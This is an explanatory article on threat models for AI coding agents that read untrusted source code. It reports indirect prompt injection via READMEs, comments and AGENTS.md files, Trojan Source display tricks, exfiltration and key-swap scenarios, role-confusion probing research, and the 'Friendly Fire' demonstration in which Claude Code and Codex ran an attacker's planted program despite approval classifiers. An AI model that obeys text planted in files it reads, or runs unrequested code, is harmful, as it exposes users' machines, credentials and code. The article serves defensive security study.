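# Threat models for AI agents that read and act on source code

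## How an agent reads code and how a human reviewer does

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read and change files, run commands or use a network. Programmers use agents for tasks such as explaining an unfamiliar codebase, repairing a failing test or reviewing a proposed change. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) count agents as the third generation of AI coding tools. Code completion (2020 to 2022) suggested the next lines in an editor, chat assistants (2022 to 2024) wrote code in conversation, and agents (since 2024) open files and run programs themselves.

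Much of the code on a programmer's machine comes from strangers, such as the maintainers of open-source libraries, their past contributors, and people who file bug reports. If one of them plants text that the agent's model treats as an instruction, the agent may carry it out on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Programmers have read untrusted code for decades, and they miss things in their own ways, but nearly all the habits and tools that protect source code were developed for human readers, and an agent reads code differently.

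### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. Around it sits a program, the harness, which assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one full cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness builds the context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it when it chooses its next step. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permission rules, any guidance the user has stored, the current folder and finally the user's request. Each message carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that marks how much weight the model should give it.
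2. The model produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. The harness executes the tool call.
4. The harness appends the output to the context and queries the model again.

Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, write it more compactly. The model reads a context $ctx$ and emits a proposal $(t, \mathbf{a})$, which consists of a tool $t and its arguments $\mathbf{a}$. The harness runs the tool and appends the resulting observation $o$ to the context, so the next context is $ctx \cdot o$. The paper sorts tools by effect into Read, Write and Exec (running a shell command). Exec is by far the broadest, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install packages.

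Adding new text at the end of the prompt matters for security because the model keeps seeing what it read earlier. Bolin points out that each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the old one as an exact prefix, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. A paragraph the model read at step three is therefore still in the prompt at step forty, when the model is choosing a quite different tool call. The paragraph stays until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which might well preserve the paragraph's gist. A single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls before the user receives a message.

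Bolin's worked example involves a README, the introductory document found in most repositories. The user asks for a diagram in it, the model requests the file, and the file's contents come back as raw text inside an item marked as tool output. The harness adds that mark, but all the text inside the item comes from whoever wrote the README.

What a tool call can reach depends on the harness and its settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent started in a folder gets that folder's files, the version history and, in the terminal, "any command you could run". Permission modes control what happens before a proposed action runs. In manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In plan mode, the agent explores without editing source files. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model (an approval classifier) reviews most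 actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Codex also gives the model a description of its sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user has connected from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

### One harmless request

Suppose a programmer downloads a small open-source library and asks an agent, "Tell me whether this library is safe to use." The programmer has asked only for an opinion, not for any changes. The agent would plausibly do this in four steps.

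The agent lists the files. The harness gives the model their names, which include a README, a source folder and some tests. So far the agent has only read, but the library's author chose the names.

When the agent opens the library's README, paragraphs written by an outsider enter its context. No file has changed and no program from the library has run, but the model will choose its next tool call with those paragraphs as part of its input.

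The agent checks the version history because a new maintainer or a sudden large change would affect its answer. It usually does this by running git, the version-control program, through the shell. This still feels like reading to the user, but a permission system that sorts actions by tool counts it as running a command. The output also contains messages from everyone who ever contributed.

The agent runs the tests, which are themselves programs, and the test runner has to load the code being tested. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a common Python test runner, which executes code from the project's modules when it imports them. That code has the same access as the test process, which without a sandbox includes the user's files and network. The printed results then enter the agent's context as more text that the library's author has influenced.

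Reading turns into acting in two places. One is the test run, which executes the library's code directly, so an attacker doesn't need to mislead the model. The other is the README, where an outsider's text begins to influence which commands the harness will run next, even though the agent appears only to be looking around. A careful person following the same four steps would face the same danger at the test run but nothing comparable at the README.

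### What code review by people assumes

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) defines code review as manual inspection of source code by developers other than the author. Formal code review dates from 1976 and involved scheduled meetings and fixed procedures. Today's process is lighter, with reviewers looking at one proposed change at a time, in a web tool, when they have time. On public projects, the proposed change is usually a pull request, which any outsider can submit.

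A human reviewer assumes that reading code cannot make her follow instructions in it. If she found a comment instructing her to upload her passwords, she would not do it, and she would conclude that something was badly wrong with the contributor. A false explanation might still persuade her that bad code is good. She also decides separately whether to run the code, and she can put it off, refuse, or run it on a spare machine.

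Human reviewers still miss many security flaws. Braz and colleagues asked 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, to review a change containing two planted vulnerabilities. One leaked sensitive information through an error message, and the other protected passwords with an algorithm long known to be broken. Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, one found the leak (3%) and seven found the weak algorithm (21%). Of the 41 who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the leak and 61% found the weak algorithm. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the change, did not improve the results. Since one sentence of instruction helped so much, inattention evidently explains much of the failure, but many of the warned reviewers still missed each flaw. Reviewers in working projects seem closer to the unwarned group. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*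 (2023) examined review comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities and found that reviewers seldom discussed security defects.

Those flaws were at least visible in the code. An attacker can also write code that looks correct but does something else, as *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) notes in discussing what source review can catch. In 2021, two researchers showed that the code a reviewer sees might not match the actual program.

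*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, describes an attack that exploits the difference between the order in which computers store text and the order in which they display it. Unicode, the standard text encoding, supports scripts that run left to right and right to left, so it includes invisible characters that change the display order. Editors apply these characters when displaying code, but most compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can execute, processed the text in its stored order. An attacker could therefore show a reviewer one valid program and give the compiler another. Boucher and Anderson built demonstrations in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. In each, the program shown on the screen should have printed nothing, but the program that ran printed a line of text.

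The attacker Boucher and Anderson describe needs very little access. Submitting a pull request to the target project or to a library it depends on is enough, as is posting sample code that programmers will copy. The display misleads human reviewers, and Boucher and Anderson regarded human review as the principal control against malicious changes. When they tested viewers in October 2021, the websites of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket showed the false version in most browsers, and so did the editor Visual Studio Code, but the editor vim printed the hidden characters as visible codes. They gave vendors 99 days' notice before publication, and many of the largest compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added errors or warnings. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still includes the trick among the dangers to coding harnesses, where the new victim is the person who approves an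 agent's command based on what the screen displays.

A model receives the stored characters, converted into tokens, so its input is closer to what the compiler reads than to what the reviewer sees. This could help, because the model may notice control characters that no person would see. It also lets an outsider put text into the context that never appears on the user's screen, as attackers do with text hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests.

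Even for people, handling code can involve running it. Building a program or installing a package often runs scripts that the package's author supplied, so a developer who installs a library just to look at it may already have run part of it. Boucher and Anderson list both compromised build systems and altered source code as routes for supply-chain attackers, who aim at software upstream of their real target. Agents face the same risks, and the text they read can also steer what they do.

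### The two readers compared

| | Human reviewer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed and received | Sees a rendering of the file, which can differ from what the compiler gets | Receives the stored text, including parts the user's screen may not show |
| Effect of reading | Changes the reviewer's opinion | Adds the text to the context from which the model picks its next tool call |
| Privileges | Has her own accounts and files, but reading does not use them | Acts through a harness that may run any command the user could run |
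| Speed and scale | One change at a time, limited by attention | Up to hundreds of tool calls in a turn, with many sessions in parallel |
| Shared failure | Reviewers trained alike, or using the same viewer, miss the same things | Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and different models share some of them |

Human review, described in the left column, is a shrinking part of what happens on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Among human-written pull requests that received any review, 53% had only AI reviewers, 25% had only human ones and 22% had both. For agent-written pull requests, the share with only human reviewers was 8%. The comparison covers projects with at least 100 stars where agents were already submitting changes, so the figures are weak evidence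 about GitHub as a whole. They may also overstate human review, because the paper counts comments as short as "thanks". Across the larger set of repositories that agents contributed to, 61% of agent-written pull requests got no review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also reports that the median time to merge was lower for agent-written pull requests than for human-written ones in every month it covers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand it, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. A reviewer who asks why a change exists has some chance of noticing a harmful purpose even when the code itself is fine.

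The last row of the table needs some care because human reviewers, like machines, do not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers working separately from one specification produced programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Trojan Source is an extreme case, since everyone with the same vulnerable viewer saw the same false program.

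Still, swapping one model for another improves safety less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a comparison of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Code from different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Other work it cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. These results concern accidental errors, and attacks might behave differently. But an attacker can test his text on a copy of the model beforehand as often as he likes, an advantage he doesn't have against a project's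 maintainers.

### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A threat model identifies the assets to protect, the possible adversaries, their entry points, and what the defender assumes to be trustworthy. Boucher and Anderson's short list of ways to get text into a codebase covers the adversaries. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, distinguishes several kinds of adversary. The one that matters most for source code is the malicious content provider, who controls some data that the agent may consume and need never use the agent or have any contact with its user. The assets at risk include private data, credentials, the machine and the integrity of the agent's behaviour.

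A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. Bouras and colleagues place one inside the model's context. In a session that a developer starts, they trust the developer's request, the system prompt the developer configured and the developer's private settings. They don't trust anything that comes from the repository or from a command's output, including project configuration files, which any contributor can modify. Because the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, they also treat every tool call as an untrusted request. Dehghantanha takes the same view, calling the model an "untrusted code generator". In the library example, the README crosses one boundary when it enters the context, and the model's next tool call crosses another when it leaves the context.

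Indirect prompt injection joins those two crossings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, with the attacker's text in places like comments, configuration files and pull-request descriptions. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

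Those percentages are hard to apply to real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, which is more than a stranger planting a comment would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the percentages also exclude attacks that worked but were noticed, which makes them lower. The models are also about a year old. The finding that attacks transfer between models probably does apply to real use. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families, although the competition may overstate transfer somewhat because participants could take an attack that had succeeded on one model and adapt it to another.

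A successful injection can matter a great deal even when its author has no account on the machine, because the agent acts with its own permissions. Computer security calls such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the term from an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

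Hardy goes through the possible culprits and finds that the code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with both its own authority and its user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Checking for the forbidden name would not have helped much, since the same directory held other sensitive files and legitimate requests might use that directory too.

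Bouras and colleagues apply the idea to coding agents. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files and commands the harness uses them on. The parallel is good but not exact, and the agent's case is worse. Hardy's user had to supply a file name in the one place where the compiler expected it, so an engineer could find that place and inspect it. A coding agent has no single place to inspect, because any text in its context might affect any later tool call.

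### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a programmer who had earlier coined the term "prompt injection", warns users against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this particular theft, because the attacker then has no way to plant the instruction, no private data to take, or no way to get the data out.

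The argument depends on the claim that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. Willison accepts that filters and careful prompting make attacks less likely to succeed, but he doesn't think that is enough. He remarks that a product advertised as catching 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. Vendors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. By Willison's account, they mostly fixed the cases reported to them by closing the route through which data could leave, without changing the model's tendency to follow untrusted instructions.

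A coding agent on an ordinary laptop tends to have all three ingredients before the user configures anything. The private data is in the home folder, saved credentials and other projects. The repository is the untrusted content. The shell usually provides external communication because it can reach the network, and Willison counts anything that can make a web request as a possible way to send data out. Removing any of these has a drawback. The programmer who asked about the library can't remove the untrusted content, because it is what she wants reviewed. She could cut the network, but then the agent can't download what the tests need. The least disruptive choice is probably to run the agent somewhere that holds no secrets, which she would have to set up before asking her question.

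However, the trifecta is a test for theft, and an agent that passes it can still be used for sabotage. Bouras and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent repairing a login module. A note planted in the test output leads it to replace a signing key in the source code with one the attacker knows. The agent needs no access to secrets for this and sends nothing out. Once the developer commits the change, the attacker can forge login tokens.

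## Why comments and documentation become instructions

A coding agent may carry out the comments in a source file, whereas a compiler discards them and a human reader takes them as advice. Three things make this likely. First, the model receives all its input as one stream of text, and the labels that mark the source of each passage only partly control how the model treats it. Second, documentation often exists to tell people what to run, and users want their agents to act on it. Third, harnesses deliberately load some repository files as guidance. Better labels would help with the first problem but do little about the other two, where the agent is doing roughly what its developers intended.

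### One stream of text with role labels

The roles in an agent's context (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) are labels inside the text. Before the model runs, software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and inserts markers where each message begins and ends. These markers don't stop a passage from influencing what the model does next.

Developers try to give the labels force through training. The rule they train is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024: when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted role. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI uses:

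$$\text{system} \succ \text{developer} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}$$

They also define how it works. At the start, $F_0$ contains every response the model could give. Going down the ranking, $S_k$ contains the responses that obey the instructions of the $k$-th role, and $F_k$ contains those still allowed once the model has taken that role into account:

$$F_k = \begin{cases} F_{k-1} & \text{if } F_{k-1} \cap S_k \text{ is empty} \\ F_{k-1} \cap S_k & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

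If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

This definition causes a problem for source code because it drops a lower-ranking instruction only when that instruction conflicts with a higher one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a library, and the README tells its reader to run a script. The agent can do both, so the definition doesn't drop the README's instruction. A system message forbidding commands that the user didn't ask for would create a conflict, but somebody has to write it first. OpenAI (2025) sets a stricter default in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Under that default, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

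Training strengthens the instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks. In each task, a second model kept writing new low-ranking messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule, and a short program checked whether it had. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight.

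The boundary between user and tool output appears weaker than the one between system and user. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 instruction conflicts. Average compliance with the higher-priority instruction was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system message, but 69.6% when text returned by a tool interfered with the user's request. Overall scores varied widely across configurations, from 32.9% to 97.8%. Several models were also better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring planted text meant to change the language or facts of their answers. This matters when someone asks an agent whether a library is safe, because a false answer is harmful even if the agent takes no unauthorised action.

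The labels are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current methods assign privilege using role labels that developers fix during training. A maintainer's build notes, a stranger's bug report and the output of a test run would normally reach the model as tool output with the same rank, although a programmer would trust them very differently.

### Role confusion

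Models can confuse who wrote what even when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models editing requests in which a user pasted some text and then typed a casual remark on the next line. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced this in 19 of the 20 models, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the rate fell from 19% to 2%. Claude Code's chat box in Visual Studio Code now marks longer pastes so that the model can tell them from typed text.

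The mistake became more common when the remark resembled the pasted material, such as a code comment typed after code. Opus 4.8 treated those remarks as part of the pasted material 56% of the time. The new remarks differed in meaning as well as style, so style may not explain the whole increase, but the result suggests that models infer where a passage came from partly from its style.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looked for the same habit inside the model. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for role, meaning which speaker the model's internal state assigns to a token.

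Ye and colleagues trained probes on ordinary web text that contained no conversation, placing each passage under each of five labels (system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool). They used 1,250 text sequences per model and one probe per layer. Because the words were the same under every label, a probe could learn only the label's effect on the hidden state. In ordinary conversations, user messages carry a user label and also sound like a person asking for something, so a probe trained on them might learn either the label or the style.

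The researchers then applied the probes to real dialogue. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% on the reasoning measure with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. A probe that had learned only the effect of labels also responded to style, which implies that the model represents the two in much the same way.

To imitate an agent reading a file, the researchers put user messages from 200 real conversations under a tool label. Across four models, the probe still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to "user", not much less than under the correct label, and never more than 20% to "tool". Text written like a user's request therefore still registered as one despite the tool label. One likely reason is that label and style nearly always agree in training conversations, so training does little to teach a model to distinguish them.

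Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and they tested whether it predicts successful attacks. They asked an agent with shell access to summarise a web page in which they had planted a request to send a file of secrets to a remote server. Over 1,000 attempts, they kept the request the same, varied the text around it, and measured how strongly the request registered as user text before the model generated anything. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The shell gave the web page's author the means to take the file, but the tool label failed to keep the model from treating the page's text as the user's, and a README reaches a model under the same label.

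The rise from 2% to 70% doesn't prove that role confusion is the whole cause. The surrounding text might also have made the request seem more plausible or relevant to the task. The relation held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the kind of surrounding text, which makes that explanation less of a concern. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest current models could behave differently.

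### Recognising an attack and complying with it

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a planted instruction. It could identify the text as tool output and therefore not obey it, whatever the wording, or it could match the text to attacks from its training. They think current models mostly rely on matching, which would explain why models with nearly perfect benchmark scores still fail against people who keep trying new wordings. In their view, the underlying problem is that the model misperceives where the instruction came from and so acts on it.

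*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) complicates this. Wen, Liu and colleagues gave five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters the role of a customer-service assistant and sent them messages, some of which told them to abandon that role. In the model they examined most closely, a probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first.

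The researchers then looked for the layer at which this information affected behaviour. They took runs in which the model had complied with an attack, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted, and let it continue. This changed very little in the early layers, but in the late layers it turned compliance into resistance in 77% to 92% of cases. So a model can have a clear internal sign that it is under attack and still comply.

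The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile because Wen and colleagues' probe detects whether an attack is present, while Ye and colleagues' probe detects who seems to be speaking. A model could recognise suspicious wording without registering that the words came from a file. Some of Wen and colleagues' evidence supports this. A detector reading the first layer caught only 13.3% of attacks after the researchers disguised the spelling, so much of the early signal seems to come from surface wording. Their main attacks were also in the user's message and correctly labelled, so the model had less opportunity to mistake who was speaking.

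In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can favour the less trusted party even when the labels are correct. They gave eight models harmless conflicts between system and user, such as whether to answer in plain prose or a structured format. The share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96% across the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model at 10%, a probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for predictions based only on the type and wording of the conflict. The researchers raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts by altering the model's hidden states. Some models evidently don't follow the hierarchy even though they have the information they need to do so.

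Wen and colleagues' result is less certain for coding agents than for chatbots. On two public collections of more varied attacks, their intervention worked only about 12% of the time. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it did no better than random noise on one set of prompts, but it reversed 95.5% of cases in a small pilot that used hidden states from direct attacks. The effect was also weaker in reasoning models, in agents working over several steps, and in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. The two gpt-oss models that Ye and colleagues probed are mixture-of-experts models.

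Developers who train models need to know which account is right, because one suggests fixing how models represent sources and the other suggests working on the later step from recognition to action. Someone who only uses an agent can draw the same practical conclusion from both, that the label on a passage only changes the odds that the model will obey it.

### The legitimate authority of documentation

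Even a model that could perfectly identify the source of every passage would have to decide what to do with a README that explains how to install the software, or a comment warning against editing a generated file by hand. People write such text so that readers will act on it. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a failing test expects it to find and follow the project's test instructions. An agent that ignored such text would use the wrong tools or lose its edits the next time the file was regenerated.

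Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool output has no authority by default, but users can implicitly delegate authority to it. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects it to act in line with AGENTS or README files and relevant code comments. Repository text can therefore gain some authority from the user's request, and the model has to judge how much.

Under the Model Spec, the model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

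An agent can judge how much to trust a file partly by its location. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md file in the current folder more likely to be trustworthy than a text file in the user's downloads, and says the model should not trust a random web page at all. This is sensible when a programmer is working on her own project, but location is a poor guide when she has just downloaded a stranger's library, because the stranger may also have written its AGENTS.md file.

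The wording of the user's request should help an agent decide whether to follow instructions it finds in a project. Someone who asks for a new feature has reason to want the project's conventions followed, but someone who asks whether a library is safe has delegated almost nothing to its author. OpenAI tells the model to consider how far the user's instructions permit it to follow the text it finds. But an agent has to read and sometimes run a project to assess it, and the documentation explains how, so even a cautious agent has some reason to follow it.

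Even when a user explicitly tells an agent to follow a document, some instructions in it may not be safe to follow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security updates on a company wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to add an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask, because an IT department would be unlikely to want that. The danger is clear from the instruction itself, but instructions in a repository are often harder to judge. A request to run a setup script before the tests looks the same whether or not the script is harmful, so the model would have to inspect the script and perhaps whatever it downloads.

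Stricter refusal also has drawbacks. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to distrust every request to upload a file must also distrust the user's own requests, which makes it less useful and shifts control from the user to the model's judgement of what is allowed. They see this as a reason to improve how models perceive roles. But even a model that perceived roles perfectly would know only that documentation came from a file, and models should follow the instructions in some files.

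The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that production models do not yet fully reflect the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models sometimes generalise from their training in unintended ways.

### Files that the harness loads as guidance

The harness loads an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and presents it as guidance, whereas the model usually reads a README only after choosing to open it. Teams use instruction files to record how to build the project, which style to follow and which folders to leave alone, so that nobody has to explain it in every session.

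The harness selects an instruction file by name and location, neither of which shows who wrote it. A contributor can add or change such a file through a pull request. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) studied opencode, an open-source harness that puts the repository's AGENTS.md into the system context. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give a contributor's text there more weight than the user's own messages, and training the model to respect its labels more strictly would make this worse. Day and colleagues planted text in instruction files, documentation and source code, and found that instruction files were the most successful.

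One recommendation is that harnesses scan instruction files before loading them and flag text that reads like an order to run something. This might catch crude attacks, but instruction files normally list the commands that build and test the project, so a scanner would have to distinguish legitimate commands from malicious ones. Showing the user the file and its author before loading it would at least leave that judgment to someone who might be able to tell.

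### How often an agent obeys a planted instruction

Day and colleagues' main experiment measured how often an agent acts on text in a README. They collected 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages, each small enough for an agent to explore in one session. Acting as a malicious contributor, they added a small script to each repository and an instruction at the top of the README to run it. The script only printed two markers, to confirm that it had run. The agent was the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in opencode, with permission to run commands without asking. The user always made the same open-ended request, to explain what the code did and how it was organised, which did not call for running a script.

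They split the attack success rate into two factors. Reachability, $R$, is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file containing the planted text. Compliance, $C$, is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script. So

$$\text{ASR} = R \times C$$

For an instruction file that the harness always loads, $R$ is 1 and only compliance is left to prevent the attack.

The researchers also had a model score each repository from 1 to 10 for modularity, or how much the codebase is made up of many interacting parts. Scores in the sample ranged from 1 to 7.

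| Modularity score | Sessions | Reachability | Compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 373 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 450 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 438 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

In the least modular repositories, the agent opened the README in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed it in 47.6% of those, so it obeyed the README in about 44% of all sessions ($0.921 \times 0.476 \approx 0.44$). The rate of opening the README (reachability) barely changed across the three groups of repositories, as one would expect for a file in the top folder. Almost all of the difference in the overall rate came from how often the agent obeyed the README after opening it (compliance).

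Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a low-effort defence, but their data support this only weakly. They didn't reorganise any repository and test it again, so the more modular projects may have differed in other ways. Success rates varied even more between programming languages, from 22% for Java to 50% for Ruby. Among the parts of the modularity score, the best predictor was how far a project kept its settings in configuration files, while the division of code into separate files was not a significant predictor. Even in the most modular group, the agent ran the script in more than a quarter of sessions.

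The remaining tests used ten of the repositories, one per language. When the researchers planted the instruction in source files, the attack succeeded 38% of the time at two levels below the top folder, 24% at three and 8.5% at four. Most of this decline occurred because the agent opened deeper files less often. Depth would probably protect an agent less during a thorough security review, which ought to include files that a general explanation can skip.

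The agent complied less often when an instruction appeared later in a file. With a plain-text instruction in the README, it complied in 8% of the sessions in which it opened the file when the instruction was near the beginning, 4% when it was in the middle and 2% when it was near the end. Day and colleagues suggest that by the time the agent reached the later positions, it had read enough to treat the text as description. These rates are far below the 31% to 48% in the main experiment, so absolute levels evidently depend heavily on the set-up, and the direction of the change is the more useful result.

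The researchers also tested an instruction file as a defence. They left the planted instruction in each of the ten repositories' READMEs and added an AGENTS.md file with a policy against running scripts found in repository files. Over 1,000 sessions per condition, the share of sessions in which the script ran fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. In 17% of the sessions with the policy, the model cited it in its reasoning before declining to run the script. The authority that makes instruction files dangerous can therefore also help protect the user. Day and colleagues expect the policy to do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. In a stranger's repository, the policy would also need to be somewhere the stranger can't edit it. Opencode loads a second AGENTS.md from the user's own configuration folder, which seems a better place, although the experiment put the policy in the repository.

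All these figures come from one open-weight model in one harness that let it run commands freely, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude Code or Codex would fail with their normal permissions. Attacks succeeded far less often in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported than in Day and colleagues' main experiment, though the two sets of rates measure different things. The planted instruction was also artificial. Its bluntness may have made it easier to recognise, but it called only for a setup script, as real documentation often does. A model would have much more reason to refuse a request to send away credentials, and less reason to refuse one that fitted the user's task.

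## A security review of an untrusted library

In Day and colleagues' experiment, the user asked for an explanation of some code, which did not require running the planted script. An attacker can also plant a script that looks like part of the requested task. On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, published a demonstration in which an agent runs an attacker's program while testing a third-party library for security problems at a user's request. The researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, named the attack Friendly Fire. It worked against both Claude Code and Codex.

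### The set-up

Milanov and Khlaaf acted as the attacker, using a local copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a malicious program and a script that looked like a security checker but also started that program. They then added a few lines to the README recommending the script as a security check.

To set up the user's side, the researchers installed each agent on Linux with its standard settings and no plugins or extra tools. They asked it in one short sentence to perform security testing on the geopy folder.

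| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Permission mode | Auto mode | Auto-review |

Both permission modes use an approval classifier, which interrupts the user only for actions it classifies as risky. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that users had to turn these modes on, which limited the number of people exposed. That limit has since weakened for Claude Code. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made auto mode the default by late August. The version numbers are the ones the researchers tested, so they don't define the range of vulnerable versions.

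The agent explored the folder, read the README and found the recommended checker. It inspected the script and the program, concluded that they were safe, and ran them without asking the user. In some runs it skipped the script and started the program directly. The attacker's code then ran on the user's machine, which is known as remote code execution. The attacker had to get files into the library but did not need an account on the machine or any contact with the user.

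Claude Code has a trust prompt, which asks the user whether to trust a newly opened folder. Earlier attacks often used configuration files, which the harness acts on directly, and the AI Now Institute counts three patches that Anthropic had issued for such attacks in the previous six months. This attack used a README, which the model reads as ordinary text and the harness does not act on, so it did not depend on the user accepting the trust prompt. It also did not need an instruction file, although Milanov and Khlaaf got variants to work through CLAUDE.md and its Codex counterpart.

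### Why the agent ran the program

The user had asked for security tests and the README described one, so the agent had a reason to run it. The README didn't conflict with the user's request, so the instruction hierarchy gave the agent no reason to ignore it, and a project's own checking tool looks like something the request covers. But the agent was relying on the library's own documentation to judge whether the library could be trusted, which was what the user wanted to know.

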